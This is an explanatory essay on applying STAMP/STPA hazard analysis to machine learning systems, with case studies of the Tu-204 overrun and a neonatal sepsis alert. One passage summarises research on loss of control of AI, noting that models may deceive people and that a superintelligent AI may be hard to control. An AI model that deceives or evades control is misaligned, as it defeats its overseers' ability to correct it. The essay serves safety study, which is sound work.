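# Can interaction-level safety analysis be applied to machine learning systems, or are they too complex for it?

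## Component failures, unsafe interactions and kinds of complexity

Safety engineers try to prevent accidents in aircraft, chemical plants, railways, medical devices and other systems that can injure people or destroy property. For most of the twentieth century, they did this by asking how a part such as a pump or a relay could fail, how often it would, and what would follow. Since the 2000s, a school led by Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that this approach misses much of what goes wrong in modern systems. In an interview with MIT News, she said that accidents increasingly come from unsafe interactions among components that have each met their requirements. Her school's theory of such accidents is called STAMP. Engineers have used its method for finding them in advance, called STPA, on aircraft, cars, medical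 devices and power plants.

Machine learning adds a new kind of component to these systems. A machine learning model gets its behaviour from training on data, and no engineer writes that behaviour down beforehand. People disagree about whether interaction-level analysis still works when a system contains such a component, and the disagreement depends on a few ideas that are older than machine learning.

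### Reliability and safety

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the school's main book, distinguishes reliability from safety, though everyday speech treats them as the same. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. A component failure occurs when a part does not do what its specification says. Safety is the absence of losses such as death, injury, pollution or a wrecked spacecraft. In *Safety-III*, Leveson leaves it to the system's stakeholders to decide which losses are unacceptable.

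NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 even though its parts were reliable. Its software was supposed to cut the descent engines when sensors in the landing legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also gave spurious signals during the descent, which was normal for that hardware, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. According to Leveson's lecture *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, that part of the software should not have been running yet, but the programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The legs met their requirements, and so did the software, whose engineers had been told that such signals meant a landing.

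A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks is the opposite case. Even if it fails every week, trains run late but nobody gets hurt, because its designers chose a harmless failure state.

Making a component more reliable can make the system less safe. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but when it does rupture, the pressure inside is higher and the damage may be worse.

The bad specification of the lander's software can fairly be called a failure too, but calling it one makes little difference to the remedy. More testing of the legs against their requirements, or of the software against its own, would not have exposed the problem, which lay in what each set of requirements left out about the other part. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, a loss that arises from how parts act on one another, even if each part met its specification.

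She argues that such accidents are becoming more common because engineers can't exhaustively test systems that contain a large amount of software. They could test the simpler electromechanical systems of the past that way and remove the design errors before anyone used them, which left broken parts as the main concern.

### Looking for failures

Leveson's method is usually compared with two older ones. Failure mode and effects analysis works forwards. The engineer lists the parts and the ways each can fail, then traces how each failure would affect the rest of the system. For example, one entry might be that a cooling valve sticks shut, causing the reactor to overheat.

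A fault tree starts from the event to avoid, such as the loss of all wheel braking on an aircraft. The analyst asks what could cause that event, then what could cause each of those causes, down to single parts. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them would be enough, and an AND gate joins causes that have to occur together. From the probability that each part fails, the analyst can calculate the probability of the event at the top and compare it with a target. An example in ARP 4761, a guideline for certifying commercial aircraft, sets the limit for losing all wheel braking during a landing or a rejected take-off at one in two million flights.

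Leveson (2004), in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, treats both methods as ways of drawing chains of events, and notes that the events are almost always failures, human errors or releases of energy. Engineers who use these methods therefore make a part stronger, or add an AND gate by fitting a second part that must also fail before an accident can happen.

The arithmetic of that second part is attractive. Suppose a braking channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If two such channels fail independently, both fail together in

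1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of demands. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that takes out the other channel as well, such as a flooded equipment bay or a mistake in the maintenance manual. These shared failures alone occur in

5% × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

of demands. The remaining 95% still coincide by chance a little less than once in a million, which barely alters the total. A small shared fraction has made the pair about fifty times worse than the first sum promised. A third channel would hardly help if the same cause reaches it too.

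Two copies of the same program share 100% of their design errors. Redundancy can also introduce new problems. Leveson reports that on an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of the control software, every software problem in flight testing came from the code that managed the redundancy. The control software itself was much simpler and worked perfectly.

The older methods are still useful, and a careful fault tree can represent shared failures, but Leveson objects to what these methods leave out. In her lecture, she draws scenarios that involve failures and scenarios that are unsafe as two overlapping circles. She puts failure mode and effects analysis with the failures that harm nobody, fault trees in the overlap, and three question marks in the region that is unsafe without any failure. Such scenarios do exist, although the drawing also promotes her own method for analysing them.

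### The Tu-204 at Vnukovo

On 29 December 2012, a Tupolev Tu-204 of the Russian airline Red Wings ran off the end of the runway at Moscow's Vnukovo airport after a flight from Pardubice in the Czech Republic. It carried eight crew and no passengers, and five of the crew died. Leveson uses the accident in her lectures as a case in which the technology did what its designers intended. The Interstate Aviation Committee's final accident report, *Окончательный отчет по результатам расследования авиационного происшествия* (December 2013), only partly supports that reading.

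A jet of this kind slows down on the runway in three ways. Wheel brakes provide most of the braking. Spoilers, panels that rise from the wing, destroy its lift and so press the wheels onto the ground. Thrust reversers are doors in the engine that swing across and redirect the thrust forwards. Reversers are dangerous if they open in flight, so the Tu-204 keeps their doors locked until at least one of the two switches on each main landing-gear leg has responded. A switch responds when the load on its leg reaches about 5.5 tonnes. The spoilers deploy automatically only when all four switches have responded.

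The crew had calculated a glide-path speed of 210 km/h but flew at about 255, according to the timeline on the Interstate Aviation Committee's English page about the case, *TU-204 RA-64047 29.12.2012* (2013). The aircraft touched down very softly, left landing-gear leg first, 900 to 1,000 metres along a 3,060-metre runway, in a crosswind from the right of up to about 11.5 metres per second. The left and right legs never carried enough load at the same time on the runway, so the reversers stayed locked and the spoilers stayed down. Brake pressure reached only the wheels of the left leg, where the anti-skid system kept it low because the tyres had too little grip.

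All of this followed the specified logic. The investigators found the switches sound, and a simulation by Tupolev confirmed that at that speed and bank angle they should not have signalled a landing on both legs. The designers had used load on both legs to indicate that the aircraft was on the ground, but an aircraft that is on the ground, still moving fast and partly supported by its wings, produces the same signal as one in the air. The design was also circular, because the spoilers put weight on the wheels, but the automatic spoilers would not rise until there was weight on the wheels.

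The aircraft sped up for a different reason. The captain pulled the reverse levers to maximum in one movement, although the flight manual calls for a stop at an intermediate notch to check that the reverser doors have opened. A mechanical interlock should then have held both engines at idle while the doors were shut, but it held neither, and both engines ran up in forward thrust. The aircraft had slowed to about 200 km/h but now accelerated to 240, which took still more weight off the wheels. The crew tried reverse again with the same result. Thirty-two seconds after touchdown, the aircraft left the runway at about 215 km/h. On the rough, snow-covered ground past the runway's end, both landing gear legs finally compressed and the spoilers came up. The aircraft hit a slope by the Kiev highway at about 190 km/h.

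Leveson's lecture *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* gives a shorter version, in which a soft touchdown and a crosswind keep the switches from responding, and the pilots add power because they believe the reversers are opening. She does not mention the interlock, and her diagram shows a software controller not acting on the pilots' command. The Interstate Aviation Committee instead describes a lock in the hydraulics, with analogue signals from the switches. The committee gave the cause as the misadjusted interlocks together with the crew's handling of the spoilers and reversers. It listed the missing switch signal among the contributing factors, but said that the order implies no ranking. The crew could have raised the spoilers by hand, which does not depend on the switches. A test flight by Tupolev showed that this would have stopped the aircraft on the runway even after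 the first failed attempt at reverse. Training did not cover the situation, and the available simulators could not reproduce it.

The interlocks are also relevant to the calculation about shared failures. Both engines' interlocks had the same fault, although two different organisations had installed the engines fourteen months apart. The investigators traced the fault to causes the two had in common: the mechanism was less stiff than the manuals assumed, the aircraft and engine manuals gave different tolerances, and mechanics had most likely signed for some checks without doing them. On another Tu-204, the investigators adjusted an engine exactly as the aircraft manual required, and its thrust still rose when they pulled the lever with moderate force. Whether such an interlock has "failed" depends on which manual counts as its specification.

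One member of the investigating commission dissented and called the interlock a design error. Citing the companies that had designed the aircraft and the engine, the commission replied that the requirement to hold the engine at idle applied to faults in the reverser system, and that the reversers had had no fault. On that reading, the requirement covered reversers that stay shut because of a fault, but not reversers kept shut by a working lock.

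The Tu-204 accident is therefore a mixed case. It began as an interaction accident, and a shared component failure and the crew's departures from procedure then made it much worse. The interaction also happened on other flights. The committee counted four landings within ten days in December, including this one, in which the switches had not responded. The four involved two aircraft, and another of them, at Novosibirsk, had also ended off the runway. The committee advised Tupolev to consider changing the logic so that it would work with light loads, soft touchdowns and strong crosswinds.

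A purer example, which Leveson credits to her colleague John Thomas, comes from the Boeing 787. One module detected smoke in the battery bay and ran the fans that blow it overboard. A separate power unit responded to low battery voltage by shutting down various electronics, including the ventilation. In a battery fire both conditions hold at once, so the power unit shuts down the ventilation and the smoke can't be cleared, even though the software satisfies all its requirements.

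A table of failure modes for the Tu-204 would have a row for the interlock, but no obvious row for a working switch on a lightly loaded landing gear leg. A fault tree could include that condition, but only if the analyst thought of it.

### Three kinds of complexity

According to Leveson, why an analyst might not think of it depends on the kind of system. She sorts systems into three classes, adapted from a 1975 textbook by Gerald Weinberg. The division goes back to a 1948 essay by the mathematician Warren Weaver. Psych Safety's *Science and Complexity*, a short guide to the essay, gives the motion of a billiard ball and of the planets as examples of the simplest class, in which a system's behavior depends on only two or three variables.

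*Engineering a Safer World* calls this class organized simplicity. Analysts can take such a system apart, study the pieces and combine the results, a method Leveson calls analytic reduction. Structural mechanics works this way. The method assumes that each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, that there are no feedback loops, and that interactions can be studied between two parts at a time.

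A gas is an example of unorganized complexity. It has far too many molecules to follow individually, but they are interchangeable and move randomly enough for averages to describe the whole. Statistics suits such systems, and its results become more accurate as the number of molecules grows.

Organized complexity lies between these. The parts interact too much to be studied separately, and the system is too structured for its averages to mean much. Leveson places many of the complex engineered systems built since the Second World War in this class, along with complex software, living things and societies. She prescribes systems theory for them, which means studying the system as a whole and examining how each level constrains the level below.

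The Tu-204's brakes show the weaknesses of the other two methods. The switches and the reverser lock each pass a test on their own. The problem was a loop that ran from thrust to speed, to lift, to the load on the landing gear and back to the lock, so inspecting the parts separately would miss it. Averages over thousands of ordinary landings would not have helped much more, because they are a poor guide to how an empty aircraft behaves when it floats down fast in a crosswind.

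The classes have no sharp borders, and engineers have no instrument for determining which one a system belongs to. Leveson writes that complexity can be defined as "intellectual unmanageability". By that definition, a system's complexity depends partly on the people managing it and the tools they have.

### Models and machine learning systems

People often conflate models with machine learning systems when they argue about the safety of machine learning. A model is the trained network or function alone, which takes numbers as input and produces numbers as output. A machine learning system consists of the model, its data and training process, the software around it, its users and operators, and the organisation that runs it.

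Suppose a model reads chest X-rays and scores each one for the likelihood of pneumonia. Its error rate on a set of test images is a property of the model, but harm to patients also depends on the people and equipment around it. The hospital has to choose a score above which someone acts. The radiologist may see the score before looking at the image and be swayed by it, or see it only afterwards. The hospital may later buy a new scanner whose images look slightly different. A patient with pneumonia could go home untreated even if every part of this system met its specification.

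Leveson treats safety as a property of the system in this sense. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that a statement about a valve's safety is meaningless without knowledge of the plant around it, and she says the same of a software module. *Safety-III* gives the example of a gun, which fires as reliably in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert but is far more dangerous in the mall. If this is right, calling a machine learning model safe is also meaningless without knowledge of the system it is used in.

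Unlike a valve, which comes with a specification, a trained model often comes with a target score on test data and no account of what it should do with each particular input. Leveson points out that where nobody has stated or assumed any requirements, no behaviour can count as a failure. After an accident, it may therefore be hard to decide whether the model failed, or did everything required of it and interacted badly with the rest of the system. The test score is also a statistical tool of the kind that suits a gas, and it can be trusted to the extent that the cases met in use resemble those in the test.

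### Four views

Four positions on whether the analysis carries over to machine learning can each be put in a sentence.

- Leveson's school holds that it does, because the model is one part of a larger system, and analysts can study what goes into that part and what its outputs set in motion without explaining its insides.
- The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reject as too pessimistic, implies that some accidents in complex systems with little slack will escape any analysis.
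- Some researchers in AI safety hold that a neural network is the wrong kind of object for the method, since nobody can yet describe its inner levels in terms that would let an engineer place constraints on them.
- Others hold that the method works only once developers have fixed the uses and conditions for which they intend the model, which is easier for a machine that sorts parcels than for an assistant that will answer any question.

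## How systems-theoretic hazard analysis works

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is the accident theory of Leveson's school, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method built on it. Leveson and Thomas (2018) wrote the standard handbook on STPA. The method has four steps.

### Safety as a control problem

In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing kept the system within safe limits, which Leveson calls safety constraints. Her examples include keeping a minimum distance between two aircraft and keeping a power supply off whenever an access door is open. A broken part, a wrong manual, a missing sensor or a lax regulator can each push a system past such a limit, and STAMP treats them all as failures to enforce a constraint.

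A controller is anything that enforces a constraint, such as a person, a program or an organisation. Leveson and Thomas give air traffic as an example. If every airline chose its own routes and times, each flight might be safe by itself, but too many could arrive at Heathrow at five in the afternoon. Air traffic controllers prevent this by sending instructions to pilots (control actions) and tracking where the aircraft go (feedback). Control in this sense also includes interlocks, maintenance procedures, insurance and the law.

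A controller chooses its actions using a representation of the state of the things it controls. Leveson calls this representation a process model, a term unrelated to machine learning models. A pilot holds the process model mentally, while a program stores it in variables. If the process model is wrong, a controller can follow its rules correctly and still cause an accident. The Mars Polar Lander's software did the right thing for a spacecraft on the ground, but its stored value for touchdown wrongly indicated that it had landed.

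Process models go wrong when feedback is missing, late or misleading. Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz gave Leveson and Thomas an example from a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce this cue, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The university could have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots, but the best remedy was to improve the simulator's software.

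### Losses and hazards

A sepsis warning system for premature babies can illustrate STPA's four steps. Late-onset sepsis is a dangerous infection that newborns pick up from their surroundings after the first week of life. Its symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests tend to confirm it only when it is well advanced. Doctors therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, and these can have side effects. A hospital in the Netherlands has been developing a model that predicts sepsis before a doctor suspects it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to this system while it ran in shadow mode, meaning that doctors did not yet use its output in their diagnoses.

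The first step is to list the losses that the people concerned will not accept. For the sepsis system, Rismani and colleagues list death or injury, lost time, damage to the doctors' reputation, breaches of patient privacy and poorer care.

The next step is to identify the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Designers must be able to influence a hazard and want to rule it out. The designers of a nuclear power station can't control the wind that carries radioactive material towards a city, so the hazard is the release of the material. Being in flight is not a hazard for an aircraft, even though it might crash, because aircraft are supposed to fly.

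Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, and want each one to describe the whole system without naming any of its parts. The hazards that Rismani and colleagues give for the system's use on the ward do not quite follow this rule. In theirs, the physician misunderstands the model's output, wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, or diagnoses sepsis too late. Naming the physician narrows the search too early, since a slow laboratory could also leave an infant untreated. Two broader hazards avoid this:

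- H1: An infant with sepsis goes without treatment for more than a set number of hours.
- H2: An infant receives antibiotics that it does not need.

The analysts restate each hazard as a requirement to prevent it, called a safety constraint. Infants with sepsis must receive treatment within a set number of hours, and infants must not receive antibiotics they do not need. The analysts can leave the number of hours blank until doctors agree on it.

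### The control structure

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of all the controllers in order of authority. Downward arrows show control actions, and upward arrows show feedback. An arrow means only that one part can send something to another. The message may not arrive, and the recipient may not act on it.

If the hospital requires its physicians to use the warning system, Rismani and colleagues put the system at the top of the diagram, where its control action is alerting the physician. The physician is below it and has two control actions: ordering a blood culture from the laboratory, and diagnosing and treating the infant. The laboratory and the infant are at the bottom. Test results go back to the physician, who also sees the infant's condition directly, and the warning system receives the infant's clinical data.

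If doctors can ignore the alerts, they move to the top and the alert becomes feedback. The model and the software are the same in both cases, and only the hospital's policy differs. Leveson and Thomas think that mistaking a control action for feedback rarely matters much, because the fourth step also covers missing and late feedback. But the policy may matter a good deal, because doctors who must order a test after every alert will order many unnecessary tests, and doctors who can ignore alerts will sometimes ignore one they should have acted on.

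Drawing the diagram can expose gaps before the analysis goes further. Nobody in this diagram sets the risk score that triggers an alert. Someone at the hospital or among the developers has to set that threshold, and that person will need feedback about what happens after the alerts.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst asks when each control action could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four ways. The controller may fail to give the action, may give it when it should not, may give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or may stop it too soon or continue it too long. The fourth applies only to actions with a duration, such as an alert that stays on a screen until something clears it.

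| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action for "issue alert" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The system issues no alert while an infant is developing sepsis. | H1 |
| Given | The system issues an alert for an infant who is not developing sepsis. | H2 |
| Wrong time or order | The system issues an alert only after the infant is seriously ill, or so early that a blood culture still finds nothing and reassures the doctor. | H1 |
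| Wrong duration | The alert clears after a brief dip in the risk score while the infant is still ill, or stays on after doctors have ruled out sepsis. | H1, H2 |

Each entry has to name the context that makes the action unsafe, because an alert is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. The context must be the actual situation. "The system wrongly calculates that the infant is healthy" would be a cause of the first entry, so it belongs in the fourth step. The analyst should also keep the first entry even if a good nurse would notice the illness anyway, because STPA considers the worst case, in which the nurse is busy with another child.

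Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete. This is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can only have the wrong content, timing or duration. But the proof covers only the categories, so an analyst can fill in all four and still miss a context that leads to a hazard.

Analysts also restate each unsafe control action as a constraint on its controller. This gives sensible requirements for an aircraft's brakes, such as never braking during a normal take-off. For a predictive model, however, the requirements are impossible to meet fully. Under the first two rows of the table, the system must alert the physician to every infant with sepsis and to no infant without it, but any such model will miss some cases and raise some false alarms.

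Some invented figures show what this can mean on a ward. Count one infant in the ward for one day as an infant-day, and suppose that sepsis is developing on 1% of 1,000 infant-days, or 10 of them. The model has a sensitivity of 80%, so it issues an alert on 80% of the days with sepsis. Its specificity is 90%, so it stays silent on 90% of the days without. The result is

10 × 80% = 8 true alarms

990 × 10% = 99 false alarms

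Only about 7% of the alerts are true. A ward with 20 infants would get roughly two alerts a day, and a true one about once every six days. The model would meet a specification of 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. But the staff may learn that most alerts are false, and if they act on only half of them, the system catches about 4 of the 10 cases.

The hospital could raise the threshold for an alert. Suppose this lowers the sensitivity to 60% and raises the specificity to 98%, which gives 6 true alarms and about 20 false ones. If the staff now act on every alert, the system catches 6 cases, so a less sensitive model has helped more infants. The hospital would have to measure whether real staff respond this way. STPA does not include this arithmetic, because it identifies what could happen without assigning probabilities, but analysts using it do examine the link between the alert and the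 person who receives it.

### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, analysts explain how the hazards could come about. They look for reasons a controller might take an unsafe control action and reasons a safe one might have no effect. A controller may act unsafely because it has broken down, its rules are wrong, another controller gave it a bad command, or its process model does not match reality. A safe command may not reach the controlled process, or the process may not respond to it.

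Leveson and Thomas warn against writing down single causes such as "sensor failure", because that turns the exercise back into failure mode and effects analysis. A loss scenario should describe how several factors combine. In one of their examples, a computer that should apply an aircraft's brakes after landing does nothing, because its process model wrongly indicates that the aircraft is still in the air. This error could result from failed switches, a wet runway on which the wheels slide without turning, or a crosswind landing in which the signals conflict. The crosswind case is close to what happened to the Tu-204. The handbook describes that accident and was published more than five years after it, so the example does not prove that the method could have predicted it.

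For the sepsis system, one scenario begins with a correct alert. An infant is developing sepsis, and the system alerts the physician in time. The physician has seen about twelve false alerts for every true one, assumes that this is another, and does not order a blood culture. Treatment starts too late (H1). Rismani and colleagues include alarm fatigue of this kind among their loss scenarios, and add that clinicians may disable the alerts altogether. The scenario implies at least two constraints:

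- The hospital must keep false alerts rare enough for staff to go on responding to true ones.
- Whoever sets the alert threshold must regularly receive figures on how often and how quickly staff act on alerts.

The second of these supplies the feedback missing from the control structure. Testing the model alone could not have produced either one, because the model worked as it should have.

In another scenario, the system gives no alert for an infant with sepsis. Rismani and colleagues point out that the training data may reflect the doctors' own suspicions. For example, an infant's record might include a blood test because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on such records may produce a high score only after a doctor has ordered tests. It could look accurate in shadow mode, since the doctors would go on ordering tests as usual. Once they relied on the system, they might wait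 for an alert before ordering a test, while the score stayed low because nobody had ordered one. The infant would again go untreated (H1). The Tu-204's automatic spoilers had the same kind of circular dependency.

This scenario implies constraints on two groups of people who may never meet:

- Developers must remove from the training data anything that is there only because a doctor suspected sepsis.
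- Doctors must carry out their usual checks whether or not the system has issued an alert.

Users of STPA have complained that finding scenarios feels more improvised than the third step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure with four classes of scenario. A controller may act unsafely on correct information, or it may receive wrong information. A safe command may not reach the process correctly, or the process may respond to it unsafely. The analyst writes a short, abstract scenario for each class and looks for remedies before adding detail.

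For the Mars Polar Lander, one such scenario is that the controller shuts off the engines in midair even though its touchdown input correctly shows that the lander has not landed. This scenario leads directly to a requirement that the software must never shut off the engines without an active touchdown signal, even though it seems too absurd to consider. According to Thomas, the real software lacked that requirement, which contributed to the crash. He reports that the new procedure is more rigorous and repeatable, but that its extra steps and rules take longer to teach.

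### How the work grows

The table for "issue alert" has only a few contexts, which came from thinking about the ward. A more systematic analysis would list every context. Thomas (2012) shows how to do this in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, using context tables that have a row for every combination of the relevant conditions.

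His example is a controller for train doors. The hazards are that the doors close on someone, that they open while the train is moving or away from a platform, and that people can't get out in an emergency. Whether it is safe to open the doors depends on whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency. Each condition is either true or false, so there are eight combinations.

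Thomas reduces these to four rows by marking some conditions as "doesn't matter". Opening the doors of a moving train is hazardous whatever the other two conditions are, so one row covers four combinations. A second row covers a train stopped in an emergency, when opening the doors is safe with or without a platform. The last two rows cover a train stopped with no emergency, when opening the doors is safe at a platform and hazardous elsewhere.

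A computer can generate all the combinations, and engineers then strike out the harmless ones. The computer can also look for contradictions, which are contexts where giving a command and withholding it are both hazardous. No rule for the controller can be safe in such a context, because it would have to both require and forbid the command.

A fire on a moving train may create contradictory requirements for the doors, because opening them could throw passengers onto the track and keeping them shut could trap passengers with the fire. Thomas proposes changing something else so that passengers can escape into the next carriage. The sepsis system has a similar problem when an infant's readings fit both sepsis and a milder illness. An alert could lead to unnecessary antibiotics, but withholding one could delay treatment. Here too, the remedy may be to change something else, for instance by adding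 a quick second check between the alert and the prescription.

Context tables grow very fast. With *k* possible values for each of *n* conditions, a table has *kⁿ* rows before any merging:

- 5 conditions with 3 values each give 3⁵ = 243 rows.
- 10 conditions with 3 values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rows.

Five is a modest number of conditions. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a presentation of the same method, uses five for the train doors by adding whether something is blocking the doorway and whether the doors are open or closed. For the sepsis alert, an analyst might choose the stage of the infection, the infant's weight, the completeness of the data, any antibiotics already given and the number of staff on duty. At one minute a row, 243 rows take about four hours. The larger table would take one person nearly 25 working weeks for a single control action.

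Merging rows shortens the table considerably. If one value of one condition is enough to decide the result in the smaller table, a single row replaces 3⁴ = 81. But marking a condition "doesn't matter" is itself a judgement about interactions, and it may be wrong. An engineer who made such a table for the Tu-204's reverser lock could easily have marked the crosswind "doesn't matter". The computer also combines only the conditions it is given. These come from the hazards, so a condition not mentioned in any hazard will be missing from all 59,049 rows.

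### Choosing a level of detail

STPA handles large systems mainly by starting with a few hazards and a few controllers, described at a high level. The analyst adds detail only where it helps explain how a hazard could arise. In failure mode and effects analysis, by contrast, the work grows with the number of parts.

Leveson and Thomas at first treat two or three pilots as a single "flight crew", and group the many switches and levers in the cockpit into a few broad commands such as "climb". A command to a drone may pass through a console, an encoder, a radio and a satellite, but the first diagram needs only one arrow to show this. For machine learning systems, Rismani and colleagues suggest starting with three or four controllers and controlled processes, and four or five control actions. A machine learning model can be a single box in such a diagram however many parameters it has, so the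 size of the analysis depends mostly on how much detail the analyst chooses to include.

Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show which parts are physically close or how a fire would spread. Two controllers could be far apart in the diagram even though their cables run through the same duct.

Rismani and colleagues left nurses and parents out of the sepsis diagram to keep the analysis simple, though they expect both to be involved. As a result, an analysis based on the diagram can't identify scenarios in which a nurse silences an alert before the physician sees it, or a parent notices that something is wrong but has nobody to tell.

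Treating the model as one box also hides differences between patients. In the invented figures, the model missed 2 of the 10 infant-days with sepsis. If both misses involved the smallest infants on the ward, and the other eight cases involved larger infants, sensitivity would be 80% overall but zero for the infants who may be most at risk. A context table would show this if it had a row for very low weight, but someone would have to suspect that weight mattered before adding that row.

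The remedy is to look inside the box, but analysts don't have time to examine every box, and two analysts may choose different ones. In his 2012 report, Thomas criticises fault trees for having no rule about when to stop. He writes that engineers often stop when the causes are no longer obvious or become too complex, although the subtle causes are often the most important. Analysts face the same difficulty when deciding whether a control structure has enough detail.

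## The view that the analysis applies because the model is one part of a larger system

Leveson designed STPA for systems that engineers can't understand by taking them apart, and her introduction to the handbook lists its use on very complex systems first among its advantages. Nobody can yet understand a large neural network by taking it apart either, so people who hold this view see machine learning as another example of the kind of system STPA is already used on. They also argue that analysts only need to know how a model can affect the rest of the system, which they can work out without knowing how the model works internally. Many of the controllers in STPA analyses have always been people, whose internal workings nobody can inspect either.

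### What a model can do to the rest of the system

An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and injects insulin automatically. Suppose a machine learning model sets the doses. An analyst can identify that injecting insulin is unsafe when the patient's blood sugar is already low, and then require that the pump not inject whenever the sensor reading is below some limit. Neither step requires knowing why the model would set a particular dose, so both work as well for a network with a billion parameters as for a three-line formula.

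Kaestner and Vasilescu (2025) teach engineers this attitude in *Machine Learning in Production*, a course at Carnegie Mellon University. Students learn to treat models as unreliable components, anticipate mistakes with STPA and fault trees, and design the system so that the mistakes do less harm.

The pump's rule is simple because one reading is enough to show that the injection is dangerous. Other mistakes are harder to recognise from outside the model. In a hypothetical case, a patient needs 8 units of insulin after a large meal, but 3 units at bedtime would be too much. A pump that refuses any dose above 10 units would allow both. To stop the bedtime dose, the pump would need its own estimate of the patient's food intake and activity, about as good as the model's. Similarly, if a model writes medical advice, checking the advice requires medical knowledge. The argument is therefore strongest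 where something simpler than the model can recognise a dangerous output.

### Comparing models with people

Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, puts managers, human operators and automated controllers in one diagram and looks for the same kinds of unsafe control action in all three. An analyst can study a pilot this way without knowing anything about the pilot's neurons. The analyst can start from the pilot's belief that the thrust reversers are open and ask which displays, procedures or training could produce it.

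Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, extend the comparison to AI. They point out that people and AI models both "grow", rely on very large neural networks that are hard to inspect, and may deceive. They describe a company as a kind of superintelligence that a weaker intelligence, the chief executive, controls through layers of management. But they add that AI may differ from people in its speed, the optimisation pressure behind its behaviour and how far its deception could scale. They expect a superintelligent AI to be a different challenge from a large company.

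The comparison with pilots does answer one objection, that STPA can't be used when a controller's internal workings are unknown. Analysts don't know a pilot's internal workings either, but they still apply STPA to systems that include pilots.

But analysts know a lot about people in general. People get tired, skip steps and come to trust a machine that has been right for months, and analysts can also interview the pilot. With a model, they have to rely more on what they know about its training and past behaviour. This is sometimes enough. In the sepsis example, the worry that the model had learned from doctors' own suspicions came from thinking about hospital records, without anyone having to look inside the model.

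But models also make mistakes that nobody would expect from a person. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes a 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's design had let the driver rely too much on the automation, which is a familiar human weakness. It also found that the automation was not designed to identify a crossing lorry and could not do so. An analyst picturing a human driver would probably not check for this second problem, because people can normally recognise a lorry from the side.

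Another difference between models and people is that identical copies of a model, like copies of any other program, share the same flaws, so one is a poor check on the other. A second radiologist would usually catch some of the tumours that the first one missed.

A mistake also spreads quickly when many copies of a model are in use at once. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and, because of a mistaken belief, misjudges one in 200. The doctor makes the first mistake after about ten working days. A model with the same flaw that sees 20 patients a day in each of 300 hospitals makes about 30 such mistakes on its first day. But the hospitals' pooled records could reveal the flaw much sooner than one doctor's records would, and the developer could then correct every copy at once. Somebody has to collect those records, and an analyst can check whether the control structure includes such a person.

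Speed mainly affects two of STPA's four categories of unsafe control actions: those with the wrong timing and those with the wrong duration. Barrett and colleagues expect these to be especially hard to deal with when people have to control something much faster than they are. STPA lets analysts find delays in human control, but a hospital or a company may have no way to shorten them.

Some controls in a control structure also work only on people. Laws, licences and insurance work partly because people fear prosecution or want to keep their jobs. These motives don't affect a model in the same way, so the controls have to act on its developers and operators.

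### Dobbe's seven lessons

Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who also worked on the sepsis analysis, takes seven lessons from *Engineering a Safer World* and advises on applying each to AI.

| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's advice for AI |
|---|---|
| Reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. | Look for hazards in the whole system, including where its data come from and how people use its output. |
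| Chains of events do not describe accidents adequately. | State constraints that technology, people and institutions must enforce together. |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk. | Write down what each controller must achieve, affect, observe and know. |
| Operators' errors are a product of their surroundings. | Keep the beliefs of designers, operators and affected people about the system in line with one another. |
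| Highly reliable software can be unsafe. | Include suppliers and cloud platforms in the hazard analysis. |
| Systems tend to drift towards higher risk. | Set up audits, accident investigations and reporting systems. |
| Blame is the enemy of safety. | Agree in advance how to judge mistakes, so that people feel safe to report them. |

His example for the first lesson is a model that predicts criminal activity. Its developers may adjust it until its outputs meet some measure of fairness. But if the police use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, those arrests enter the records, and the next version of the model is trained on them. Testing the model alone would not reveal this feedback loop, because it runs from the model through the police and back into the data.

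Dobbe's example for the third is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many of them fell deep into debt and lost their homes. The authorities had used a risk classification system that discriminated by ethnicity and income. Dobbe judges this system by four things a controller needs: a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. The system could affect families, but it used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and did not account for what a false accusation would do to a household.

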